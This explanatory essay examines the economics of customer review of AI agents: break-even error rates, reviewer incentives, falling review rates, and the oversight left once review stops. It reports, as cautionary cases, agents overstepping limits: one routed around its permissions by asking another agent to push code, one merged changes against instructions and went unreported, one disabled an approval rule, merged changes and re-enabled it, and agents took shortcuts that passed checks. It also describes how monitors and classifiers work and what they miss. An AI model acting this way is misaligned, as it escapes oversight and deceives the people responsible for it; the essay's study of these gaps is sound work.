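# Who pays for AI agent oversight once customers stop reviewing

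## What customers check, and why it matters for safety

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task, such as running code, filing an expense claim or sending messages. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. The developer is the company that trains the model or sells the agent built on it, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The customer is the person or firm that puts the agent to work and uses the result; laws often call this the "deployer".

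Customers do much of the checking of AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who must supervise an agent while pursuing their own goals with it. Customers check agents to protect themselves, but their checking can also stop behaviour that would harm other people. As agents become more reliable, customers have less reason to check. It remains unsettled in AI governance what then happens to the protection of everyone else, and who would pay to replace it.

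### From every change to none

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and sells tools for building them, keeps much of its web code in one large repository. Engineers, increasingly with the help of coding agents, propose over 400 changes to it in an average week. Until recently, a person had to approve each change before it could merge into the main body of code. This is the fullest form of review, in which a person checks an agent's actions or output every time, for the customer's own purposes. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports an average wait of 29 hours from the moment a change was ready. Reviewers approved more than half of the changes without writing a comment, and passed 18% in under five minutes.

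Vercel then built a classifier on Google's Gemini model to sort changes by risk. A person still reviews changes to sign-in, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity. Changes to styling, documentation, tests and similar work can go through with automated approval. The classifier is a monitor, which is software (often another AI model) that automatically checks an agent's actions. People now do spot checks, meaning they review a sample of the work instead of all of it.

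How a firm picks the sample affects which mistakes people can catch. Vercel picks by risk category, so people may never read a change in the low-risk category. Anthropic has added a second layer of review for its own code, most of which Claude now writes. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton reports that the company reserves human review for regulated or critical code and logs every automated approval with the reasoning behind it. People then examine a sample of those approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones, so they may still find a wrong approval afterwards.

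At the last stage, nobody reviews routinely. Vercel is close to this stage for low-risk changes. An agent now reviews and merges 58% of all changes in the repository with no human reviewer, though engineers still chose to review 43% of the low-risk ones. Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* describes a software team that made human review optional for all changes. The team had agreed to keep requesting human review for riskier changes, but stopped doing so within a few weeks.

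A firm can be at different stages for different kinds of work, and it does not always move through the stages in one direction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written changes receiving some human review was rising in the projects it examined. Agents also review one another's work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in the projects it covers, agents alone had reviewed more than half of the agent-written changes that received any review.

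Audits may continue after reviews end. An audit is a planned examination of an agent, its records or its developer's practices by someone outside the team responsible. Many software firms already undergo SOC 2 audits, which test a company's controls over security and changes to its systems. Vercel says it stayed compliant throughout because such frameworks require an orderly, documented process for changes but not a colleague's review.

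An audit also depends on records, and these can mislead. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied his own company, Bashi AI, a London start-up preparing for a SOC 2 audit. In the two weeks after the company began to enforce its approval rule without exceptions, all 263 changes merged into the main code (excluding those from an automatic updating tool) had a valid approval from someone other than the author. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Manji had made some of those 71 decisions himself and left others to the agents. The records don't show which were which, and he expects an auditor to read all of them as his own approvals.

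### What the customer wants to know

A customer who reviews an agent's work wants it to be correct and useful, whereas safety oversight is any arrangement that can detect and stop agent behaviour that would cause serious harm, including harm to people other than the customer. *Aligned with whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) makes the same distinction more generally. An AI system is directly aligned if it accomplishes its operator's goals. Social alignment also covers the system's effects on everyone else, including harm that the operator does not bear.

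Vercel's experiment shows which of these a firm measures. Vercel decided in advance to end the experiment if it had to undo more than 5.1% of changes (three times the usual rate), if emergency rollbacks of the live site tripled, or if the team came to dislike the arrangement. None of this happened. Vercel undid none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, compared with 2 of the 513 that were still reviewed.

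That is fair evidence that the firm lost little by skipping review on such changes, although engineers chose which changes to have reviewed. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because a firm won't undo a harmful change unless it notices the problem and cares about it. If a change exposed a stranger's data but the site kept working, it would count as a success until somebody complained.

Reviewers' comments point the same way. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, sorted 19,007 review comments on agent-written changes in open-source projects:

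| Subject of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Whether the code does its job (function, logic, features) | 38.5% |
| Simplifying or restructuring the code | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing changes | 10% |
| Security, safety and reliability | 2.9% |

A language model sorted the comments into categories and agreed with a human annotator on about 79% of a test set, so the figures for small categories are approximate. Rare comments can still be important. Security was the main theme in 5.6% of rejected changes, compared with 3.1% of accepted ones. None of the study's twelve categories is specifically about harm to outsiders, which reviewers raised, if at all, as a matter of security or correctness.

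### What review catches on the way

The two aims overlap, so commercial review has also benefited people who never paid for it. The clearest case in the sources comes from Anthropic, which runs an agent that investigates faults in its live systems. The agent may read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it cannot change code. Clinton reports that after an upgrade to the underlying model, the agent contacted another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate stopped the attempt. The fix may well have been a good one, but the agent had found a way around the limits on its permissions, and a check on code going into production revealed this.

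Customers have a commercial reason to look for overreach of this kind, because an agent that does more than it should makes extra work. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built at Meta that compares what a developer asked for with what the agent changed. It marks down ignored instructions and risky, unrequested additions, and its most serious grade includes deleting existing functions. Meta wants these checks for software quality, but a safety reviewer would want the same information.

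Ordinary checks for correctness can also protect outsiders, but only if the faults they find get fixed. Bashi AI's product reads a borrower's financial documents and drafts a memo for the people who decide on the loan. One of its engineers noticed that two agent-built changes would let a doubtful figure pass as valid, which could have hurt a borrower who had no dealings with the agent. The engineer approved both changes on condition that someone fixed the problem, but the platform doesn't support conditional approvals, and both changes merged without the fix.

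Ending routine review removes real protection, though probably less than a rule of "a human approves everything" suggests. Vercel goes too far in calling its old rule theatre on the grounds that over half of the reviews produced nothing. The firm normally undid only 1.7% of its changes, so even careful reviewers would have had nothing to say about many of them. But reviewers also missed problems. The only rollback in the experiment that involved an incident came from a change that the classifier had marked as high risk and a person had then approved.

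### What review seldom looks for

The plainest gap in customers' checks is external harm, which falls entirely on people other than the customer who ran the agent. A customer has reason to look for it only so far as it might lead to a lawsuit, a lost client or a bad headline. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case of one firm's agents harming another firm.

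Rare faults that many customers share are hard to see for a different reason: no single customer has enough cases. Suppose that a widely used model has a dangerous fault that shows up in one change out of 10,000. A firm with 400 changes a week would meet it about twice a year. A trial of 671 changes, the size of Vercel's, would miss it altogether with a probability of about 94%. Yet a thousand such firms would between them meet it 40 times a week. Each could reasonably put its own case down to bad luck, and only someone who collected cases across customers would see the common cause. (The numbers are invented; the arithmetic holds for any fault that is rare for one firm and frequent for all of them together.)

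An agent can also behave badly and still produce a good result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh followed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analysis. One task was to measure how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent used a single fly's speed for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. The shortcut was poor science rather than an attack, but an agent that did something dangerous on the way to a correct answer would pass the same check.

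Bashi AI's records contain conduct closer to that. In August, an agent told to research, report and take no action merged two changes. The team learned of it from a routine query, not from the agent's report. On 25 September, another agent switched off the approval rule for administrators, and it and its helper agents merged nine changes before it switched the rule back on. A reviewer who read only the code in those changes could have found nothing wrong with it. Meta's test of its review tools understandably has the same limit and leaves out any problem that a reader could not identify from the changed code.

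Customers could check the steps as well as the result, but this is expensive. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a 7,230-word log. Checking the answer would take a few minutes, and few customers will pay someone to read the log when the answer is right.

### Who paid for which check

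The customer paid for reviewers' time to check quality and accepted the delay this caused. Any safety oversight was a by-product of that check, and the people it protected paid nothing for it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the customer's decision into a formula. A firm chooses its spending on verification, B, so as to make this total as small as possible:

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × L

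C(B) is the cost of checking. L is the amount of agent work the firm uses, and s(B) is the share of that work it can verify with the money it spends. τ measures how closely the agents' aims match people's intentions. ℓ matters most. It is the cost the firm actually bears for failures it did not catch, whether through liability, insurance or reputation. The firm spends more on verification as ℓ and L rise, and less as τ rises, because well-aligned agents do less damage unchecked. When ℓ is close to zero, the firm spends as little on verification as it can.

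External harm enters this calculation only through ℓ. If the law, insurers and the public charge the firm for all of that harm, the firm has a reason of its own to keep checking for it. If they charge it for only a tenth, it will check as though the harm were a tenth of its real size. Better agents then reduce spending on checks further, even if the remaining failures mostly harm outsiders. Growth in the use of agents raises that spending, and the formula alone does not show which effect is larger.

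Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, reaches a related result in a model of investment. Agents that divert computing power to unauthorised tasks raise the probability of a loss that hits the whole economy. Each owner accounts for that loss when deciding how much AI capacity to install, but treats its probability as fixed because one firm's agents barely affect it, even though all the owners' decisions together do affect it. He finds that a small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off, though more verification alone need not. Both results are theoretical and depend on how much of the cost of their agents' harm firms actually escape.

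A customer who stops reviewing is therefore making an ordinary saving, and may be right to do so. But outsiders lose a protection they never paid for and probably did not know they had. Whether that loss matters depends first on what safety oversight remains once customers no longer review routinely (the residual oversight) and which failures it can still catch. If it is too little, would developers, insurers or governments have their own reasons to pay for more? And would the ability to oversee agents closely, which depends on skilled people, records, access and tools, survive a long period in which hardly any customers needed it?

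## Telling when customers will stop reviewing

A customer has reason to keep reviewing as long as the average check saves more than it costs. Four quantities decide whether it does. The cost of one check is c, and the share of tasks in which the agent makes an error is p. The detection rate, d, is the share of real errors that the reviewer notices. L is the loss that the customer avoids by catching one error. (Catalini and colleagues used the same letter for the amount of agent work; here it is a sum of money.)

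### The break-even error rate

A check turns up an error with probability p × d, and each catch saves L, so review pays only if

c < p × d × L

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the break-even error rate, below which a review costs the customer more than it saves:

break-even p = c / (d × L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check costs $5, the reviewer notices 60% of errors, and each error caught saves $400. The break-even error rate is then 5 / (0.6 × 400), or about 2.1%. If the agent errs in 5% of tasks, the average check saves $12, so checking every task is worth the cost. If it errs in 1%, the average check saves only $2.40, so the customer loses an average of $2.60 per check.

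Whether review is worth its cost depends as much on the reviewer's detection rate as on the agent's error rate. If the detection rate falls to 0.3, the break-even error rate doubles to about 4.2%. With an agent that errs in 3% of tasks, the customer should keep a careful reviewer, who saves $7.20 per check, and drop a careless one, who saves $3.60, less than the check costs.

The cost of a check, c, includes the reviewer's time, false alarms, and delays such as the long waits at Vercel. A software firm pays for those delays even if the reading takes only five minutes. L is only what the customer saves by finding the error early. If a firm can undo a bad change in a minute, L may be small even for an embarrassing mistake.

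L also varies widely between tasks. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even error rate is 21% if catching an error saves $40, and 0.02% if it saves $40,000. Customers will therefore probably stop reviewing some kinds of task before others, as Vercel did when it kept human reviewers for payments and sign-in. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who does the same on a smaller scale. He lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do all his own coding without asking him to approve each step. But for code reviews, which affect other teams, he checks each one the agent does on his behalf.

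As in Catalini and colleagues' formula, harm to outsiders counts only if the customer has to pay for it. If each error in the example also cost a stranger $400, the customer would still stop reviewing at an error rate of 2.1%, even though review would be worth its price to the customer and strangers combined until the rate fell to about 1%.

Few customers know p or d, but they only need the product p × d, which is the share of checks that catch an error. Reviewing saves money when that share is above c / L. In the example this is 5 / 400, or one error caught in every 80 checks. Anyone who wants to predict when a firm will stop reviewing can compare the share of its checks that catch an error with that threshold.

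The count of catches has a serious weakness, because it falls both when the agent improves and when the reviewer stops paying attention. A reviewer who approved everything unread would catch nothing, and the customer might conclude that the agent no longer needed watching. A manager can tell the two causes apart by planting known errors in the work and seeing how many the reviewer finds.

Rollback figures can mislead too, because while review continues, the errors that surface later are mostly the ones reviewers missed, which make up p × (1 − d) of tasks. If a firm has to undo 1% of its reviewed changes and its reviewers catch 60% of errors, its agent errs in 2.5% of tasks. That is above the break-even rate of 2.1%, so a firm that mistook the 1% for its agent's error rate would stop reviewing too early. Vercel partly avoided this problem by counting rollbacks among changes that had skipped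 review.

### Why spot checks are a temporary stage

Factories faced this decision long before software firms did. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on manufacturing quality, gave an "all-or-none" rule for it in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). A factory divides the cost of inspecting one incoming part by the cost of letting one defective part into the finished product. If the share of defective parts is below the result, the factory should inspect nothing, and if it is above, everything. This is the customer's rule with a detection rate of 100%.

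It may seem odd that inspecting half the parts is never best. The reason is that every check has the same expected gain or loss. If a customer reviews a share f of the tasks, the average cost per task is

p × L + f × (c − p × d × L)

The part in brackets is either positive or negative. If it is negative, each additional check saves money and f should be 1. If it is positive, each additional check wastes money and f should be 0. For 1,000 tasks in the running example, the cost of reviews and missed errors together comes to:

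| Share of tasks reviewed | Agent errs in 5% of tasks | Agent errs in 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Half | $16,500 | $5,300 |
| All | $13,000 | $6,600 |

Deming's rule applies to a stable process, in which past batches are a fair guide to the next one. Agents often don't meet this condition, because when a developer replaces the underlying model or the customer starts to use the agent for a new kind of work, the old error rate may no longer hold. Spot checks then make sense because they provide new information about the error rate, but they are worth their cost only if the result could change what the customer does.

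A customer with a new agent needs to find out whether reviewers are catching errors more or less often than the break-even rate. In the example, if they were catching errors at exactly the break-even rate of one in 80, they would go 239 checks without a catch only about one time in 20. Such a run would cost about $1,200 and would be good evidence that review no longer pays for itself. If the agent errs in 1% of tasks, reviewers would catch at least one error in 239 checks about three times in four, so the customer would need more checks to be sure.

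Later spot checks guard against changes in the error rate. A firm that gives its agent 400 tasks a week and checks 20 of them would lose $52 a week on the checks, or about $2,700 a year, if the agent's error rate were 1%. If the rate jumped to 5%, full review would save the firm $2,800 a week, and the spot checks would find an error about every 12 days instead of every eight weeks. The checks would therefore cover their cost for the year if they helped the firm discover one such jump a week sooner.

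Reviewing a sample is a good bargain, but customers have sound reasons to stop. They may decide that a jump in the error rate has become unlikely, or that failed tests, complaints or a monitor would reveal one just as quickly. The agent may also become so reliable that even a large jump would not matter. At an error rate of 0.1%, errors could become 20 times as frequent before full review was worth its cost again. No plausible sample result would then change the customer's decision, so the customer would be paying for the sample without benefiting from it.

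This margin reflects only the customer's own losses. Rare errors that hurt strangers could also become 20 times as frequent without giving the customer a reason to review the agent's work.

### The price of an attentive reviewer

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is as careful on the thousandth check as on the first. But in a firm, the reviewer is usually an employee who doesn't bear the loss from a missed error, and the employer can't see how closely they read. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School modelled the contract between such an employer and worker, and they called their result the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, reports that the pay needed to keep a reviewer attentive rises sharply as the AI's errors become rare. A firm may then rationally give up on review even when a person and an AI together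 would do the best work.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result and describe Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. In their model the AI errs with probability p. The worker chooses a level of effort, e, which is unpleasant or tiring and which catches an error with probability q(e). The finished work is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker misses the error, so it is right with probability

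1 − p × (1 − q(e))

A worker who passes on the AI's output without effort is right with probability 1 − p. Effort raises that probability by p × q(e), so if the employer pays a bonus R for each correct result, effort earns the worker an extra R × p × q(e) on average. When errors become ten times rarer, the bonus must be ten times larger to have the same effect. The employer also pays it on almost every task, because almost every result is right.

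Suppose attention costs the worker the equivalent of $2 a task and catches 60% of errors. The bonus per correct result then has to be at least $67 at an error rate of 5%, and $333 at 1%. Attentive review saves the firm only $12 a task at the higher error rate and $2.40 at the lower one, so in both cases the bonus would cost the firm far more than the review saves.

More elaborate bonuses offer limited help. Yin and colleagues prove that expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p under any scheme that pays a fixed amount per correct result. They prove a weaker limit for schemes that reward the accuracy of a whole batch, for example with a large prize for a perfect score. Under these schemes, if the worker is indifferent to risk, pay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, 1/p grows tenfold but its logarithm grows by only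 50%. Under either limit, the required pay rises without bound as errors approach zero.

Random spot checks of the reviewer's results don't solve the problem. The employer checks fewer results, but a reviewer who did nothing will still pass nearly every check because the AI is nearly always right.

How far this applies to real firms depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, the employer can't observe effort, although some real firms could at least record whether a reviewer opened the file. The worker cares only about pay and effort, and knows how often the AI errs. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but the model doesn't test it.

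This argument depends heavily on the assumption that pay cannot fall below zero. If an employer could fine workers $67 for each wrong result, the fine would motivate them as much as the bonus does, and they would seldom have to pay it. Employers can rarely do this, but they can dismiss people, which works somewhat like a fine no larger than what the job is worth to the worker.

The theorems also cover only pay that depends on whether the finished work was right, so they don't apply to a bounty for each proven error a worker catches. The bounty would have to grow as errors became rarer, but the employer would pay it less often, and for a worker indifferent to risk the two effects cancel out. Few people, however, want their wages to come in occasional large sums, and somebody would have to confirm that each reported error was real.

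Yin and colleagues propose a more practical solution called sentinel auditing. The employer deliberately makes the AI wrong in a small share of tasks and pays a bonus when the worker corrects one of these errors. The worker's incentive then depends on the share of planted errors, which the employer controls, rather than on the AI's own error rate. If the employer in the example planted errors in 5% of tasks, a bonus of $67 per correction would again be enough. The employer would pay it in only 3% of tasks, or an average of $2 a task, however good the AI became. The planted errors have to look like natural ones, or workers will learn to spot them and check the rest less carefully. Yin and colleagues developed the idea mainly for data labelling, where planting a wrong label does no damage. An employer would have to be more careful about planting errors in the work of an agent that sends payments.

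As errors become rare, a customer who doesn't use such a scheme can either pay more for attention, which raises c, or accept less of it, which lowers d. Both raise the break-even error rate, so the customer will stop reviewing sooner than a calculation with fixed c and d implies. If reviewers lose skill because they seldom find errors, d would fall further. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Cachon's similar point about price, that motivating inspection can become very expensive for a firm's owner, especially as AI improves.

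*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) extends this line of work to workers who misjudge an AI's capability and set their effort accordingly. A reviewer who thinks an agent errs in 0.1% of tasks will check its work only as carefully as that rate warrants, even if the true rate is 2%.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when an AI gave a confident prediction, although they also gave its predictions too little weight. The best policy in their setting was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Also giving people AI predictions to help them added almost nothing. Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon gives similar advice based on pay, since people can focus their attention at little cost when an AI is predictably weak at certain tasks. This advice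 makes commercial sense, but following it means no person reviews the cases where an agent is confident but wrong.

### Review rates in firms and open projects

The best evidence on a single firm comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within 12 months. The company supplied records of 196,212 changes by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

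By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the changes, and the volume of changes had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of people acting as reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. Review changed as follows:

| Share of changes with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
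| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of close attention to give as their workload grew, though a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

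The study did not measure the agents' error rate before review, so these figures don't show that customers relaxed because the agents had become reliable. The pressure to review less came from the volume of changes. Under the break-even rule, each check became harder to justify because an hour spent reviewing one change was unavailable for the others. Customers can therefore stop reviewing agents that have not improved.

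The company also saw little reason to return to more human review. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and incidents. Their review figures are simple trends from one company, where developers had unlimited access to AI tools and were strongly encouraged to use them, and two thirds of changes still had a human reviewer.

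Open-source projects appear to have gone further in dropping human review, though much depends on what they are compared with. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* draws on AIDev, a large collection of changes that agents proposed to public projects on GitHub. Of 33,596 agent-written changes, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from other agents, so 84% had no recorded human review.

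The figure falls to 70% in projects for which the study also has changes written by people, and it is 69% for the people's changes. These projects review people's work about as rarely as agents' work, so the use of agents can't explain most of the missing review.

The kind of human involvement did differ. People alone reviewed 17% of the human-written changes but only 6% of the agent-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of the comments on people's changes. Someone who gives an agent an instruction like this is involved in the work but isn't necessarily evaluating it.

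*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection and found a much larger gap. It added 174,567 human-written changes from the same projects and periods, and counted any comment or review by a person other than the author as a response. Among merged changes that a person had written with an AI's help, 79% had received no response, compared with 20% of merged changes written without AI. The two studies use different comparison groups and also sort the changes differently. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* counts all agent-written changes together, while *On Autopilot?* separates those submitted by bot accounts. Neither study can show why a given change went unreviewed, though Gao and colleagues suspect that people used AI mainly for easy tasks.

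Their most informative result is that only 1.3% of changes submitted by accounts they identified as bots closed without a comment or review from a person. People seem to check an agent's work much less when a colleague submits it than when the agent submits it under its own name. They may assume that the colleague has already read it, and if the colleague is relying on them to read it, nobody does.

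AI developers are heavy customers of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that they produced more code while human review comments per line fell. The rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Comments per line is a rough measure, because it drops whenever agents write longer code, even if people comment as often as before.

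Staff at AI companies also describe less human review. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more. They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who said Anthropic was at a stage where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions, and was moving towards one where agents start most of the work. These are individual accounts, and neither gives a rate of review.

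All these records can understate or overstate how much people review. A developer may read every line an agent writes before submitting it, yet leave no trace of that review on GitHub. A record may also show a human approval when no person looked, as with the decisions at Bashi AI that agents submitted through the technical lead's account. Within one firm, the trend in recorded review is more reliable than the level, provided the firm keeps recording it the same way.

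### Approvals, interruptions and plans

Usage data from Claude Code show users deciding whether to review individual actions. In its manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Users can permanently allow certain commands or bypass all prompts.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, reports that new users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn it off. Some of the increase may be because people who trusted the agent from the start were more likely to reach 750 sessions.

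By August 2026 the habit was widespread. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. About 62% of users had at some time bypassed prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default. It based that decision partly on an experiment in which an automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

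An approval rate of 97% does not prove that people had stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The break-even rule suggests that prompts could be worth having. If reading one takes ten seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour, and 3% of prompts lead to a justified rejection, prompts break even when each rejection saves about $6. The real cost is probably higher, because a prompt also breaks the user's concentration and halts the agent until somebody answers. When users switch prompts off, they give Anthropic some evidence about c, whatever they think of p.

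Other behaviour suggests that people check differently as well as less. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers. An interruption does show that somebody was following the work, whereas a user can click "approve" without following it.

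The reasons for interruptions matter more for safety. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to customers supplying missing technical context or a correction, the most common reason. It attributed another 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. Other customers stepped in because they had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves. These are mostly the concerns of a customer who wants the job done well. Someone watching for them might notice an agent reading files it had no reason to read, but only if they were looking at the time.

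Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. This is what the rule predicts. A plan takes a minute to read, comes once per task, and often differs from what the user wanted, so reviewing one reveals a problem far more often than reviewing a single command does. Plans will probably be among the last things customers stop reviewing. But a plan covers only what the agent proposes to do. At Bashi AI, an agent instructed to take no action merged two changes anyway, and reviewing its plan would not have revealed that.

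Longer tasks weaken step-by-step approval further. Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as a search or a command) from customers who build their own agents on its models. On the simplest tasks, 87% of calls showed some human involvement. On the most complex tasks, where an agent has the most room to go wrong, the figure was 67%. A task with hundreds of steps takes more work to supervise, and the customers who attempt such tasks may also be more experienced.

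The default has since changed. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans start in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation now lists auto mode as the general starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The earlier figures therefore describe people who had to opt out of reviewing. Users must now opt in, and many who never considered whether checking was worth the effort will stop because the developer changed a setting. Anyone predicting when customers will stop reviewing should watch developers' defaults at least as closely as agents' error rates.

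### Beyond coding

Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent, so the evidence on when customers stop reviewing comes mostly from programmers. Programmers can run automatic tests that catch many errors before anyone reads the code. They also keep every earlier version, so they can often undo a mistake easily. These safeguards make human review less useful, which should lead programmers to stop reviewing earlier than other customers whose agents are equally reliable.

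An agent that sends letters, moves money or advises patients can make mistakes that are irreversible. L is higher for such work, which is a reason to review it for longer, but c may be higher too. To check a summary of a contract, a lawyer may have to read the contract. If that costs $150, catching an error saves $10,000 and the lawyer notices 60% of errors, the break-even error rate is 2.5%. This is close to the 2.1% in the coding example, even though each error costs 25 times as much. Customers will review high-stakes work for longer only if the stakes are high compared with the cost of checking.

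Feedback is also slower in much of this work. A bad change to a website may cause complaints within an hour, but an error in a loan memo may stay hidden until the borrower defaults, or forever if the error led the bank to refuse a good loan. A cautious customer who can't learn the error rate should keep up spot checks for longer, while a less cautious one will take a long period without visible failures as a reason to stop, and will do so sooner than a programmer would. The coding data can't show which response is more common. Laws and professional rules may decide the matter for some customers by requiring a person to check the work, though that person can still end up approving it without really reviewing it.

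Customers in other fields may not give up review in the same order as customers in software did, either. Programmers began by approving individual steps and reviewed less as they gained experience. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. Many people who use agents for other kinds of work will therefore start without step-by-step approval and never build a record of what their own checks would have caught. The safety figures Anthropic published to support auto mode come from Claude Code, its coding tool.

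## Listing the oversight that remains

When a customer stops reviewing an agent's work, some checks remain. A monitor may block dangerous commands, the developer watches traffic to its models, and people who are harmed can complain. Anyone judging whether these checks are enough should first list them, because the answer depends on details that a phrase like "we have monitoring in place" leaves out.

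### How to make the inventory

Start with one agent in one setting, for example a coding agent that can change a firm's live website. The same model may run with several safeguards in one setting and none in another, so a list that covers "our AI agents" in general will be wrong somewhere. Then take each layer of oversight in turn and ask five questions about it:

- What triggers it? Some checks run before every risky command, others only after a complaint.
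- What can it see? A monitor that reads an agent's commands may know nothing of their effects.
- Who runs it? The answer should name a person or team, because an alert protects nobody if no one has to answer it.
- Who pays for it now? If the customer does, the layer may go the same way as review.
- What does it miss? If anyone has measured a miss rate, write it down, along with who measured it and when.

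Oversight also depends on whether the person who notices a problem can still do something about it. Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can do, seeing its actions, being able to control it and intervening in time. They point out that a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

The table fills in the inventory for a small firm that uses Claude Code in auto mode and no longer reviews the finished code.

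| Layer | Trigger | What it can see | Who runs it | Who pays now | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check before an action | The agent tries something that could do damage | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Anthropic, with settings the firm can change | Anthropic, on individual and team plans | Harm written into the code itself; actions it wrongly takes as authorised |
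| The agent's own stops to ask | The agent is unsure, lacks something or meets a block | Its own session | The agent, with someone at the firm to answer | The firm, in staff time | Problems the agent doesn't recognise; runs with nobody to ask |
| Developer's monitoring of traffic | An automatic flag or a periodic study | Requests to its own models | Anthropic | Anthropic | What happens outside those requests; other developers' models |
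| Customer's logs and tests | A test run, or someone looking something up | The firm's code, systems and records | The firm | The firm | Whatever nobody tests or looks up |
| Complaints and incident reports | Someone notices harm and reports it | Effects, but seldom their cause | Victims, journalists, public databases | Mostly the people harmed | Harm that nobody notices or connects with an agent |
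| Outside evaluation | A developer agrees to one | Whatever access the evaluator gets | The evaluator | The developer or the evaluator | Anything outside the agreed scope and dates |

Answering the agent's questions and running the firm's own tests take staff time. A firm that stopped reviewing to save time may let these lapse too, so the inventory should be checked again some months after review ends.

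### What auto mode checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automatic check. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. Edits to files inside the project also go unchecked, partly because people can review them later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and the use of outside services, go to a classifier. Its fast first pass is biased towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

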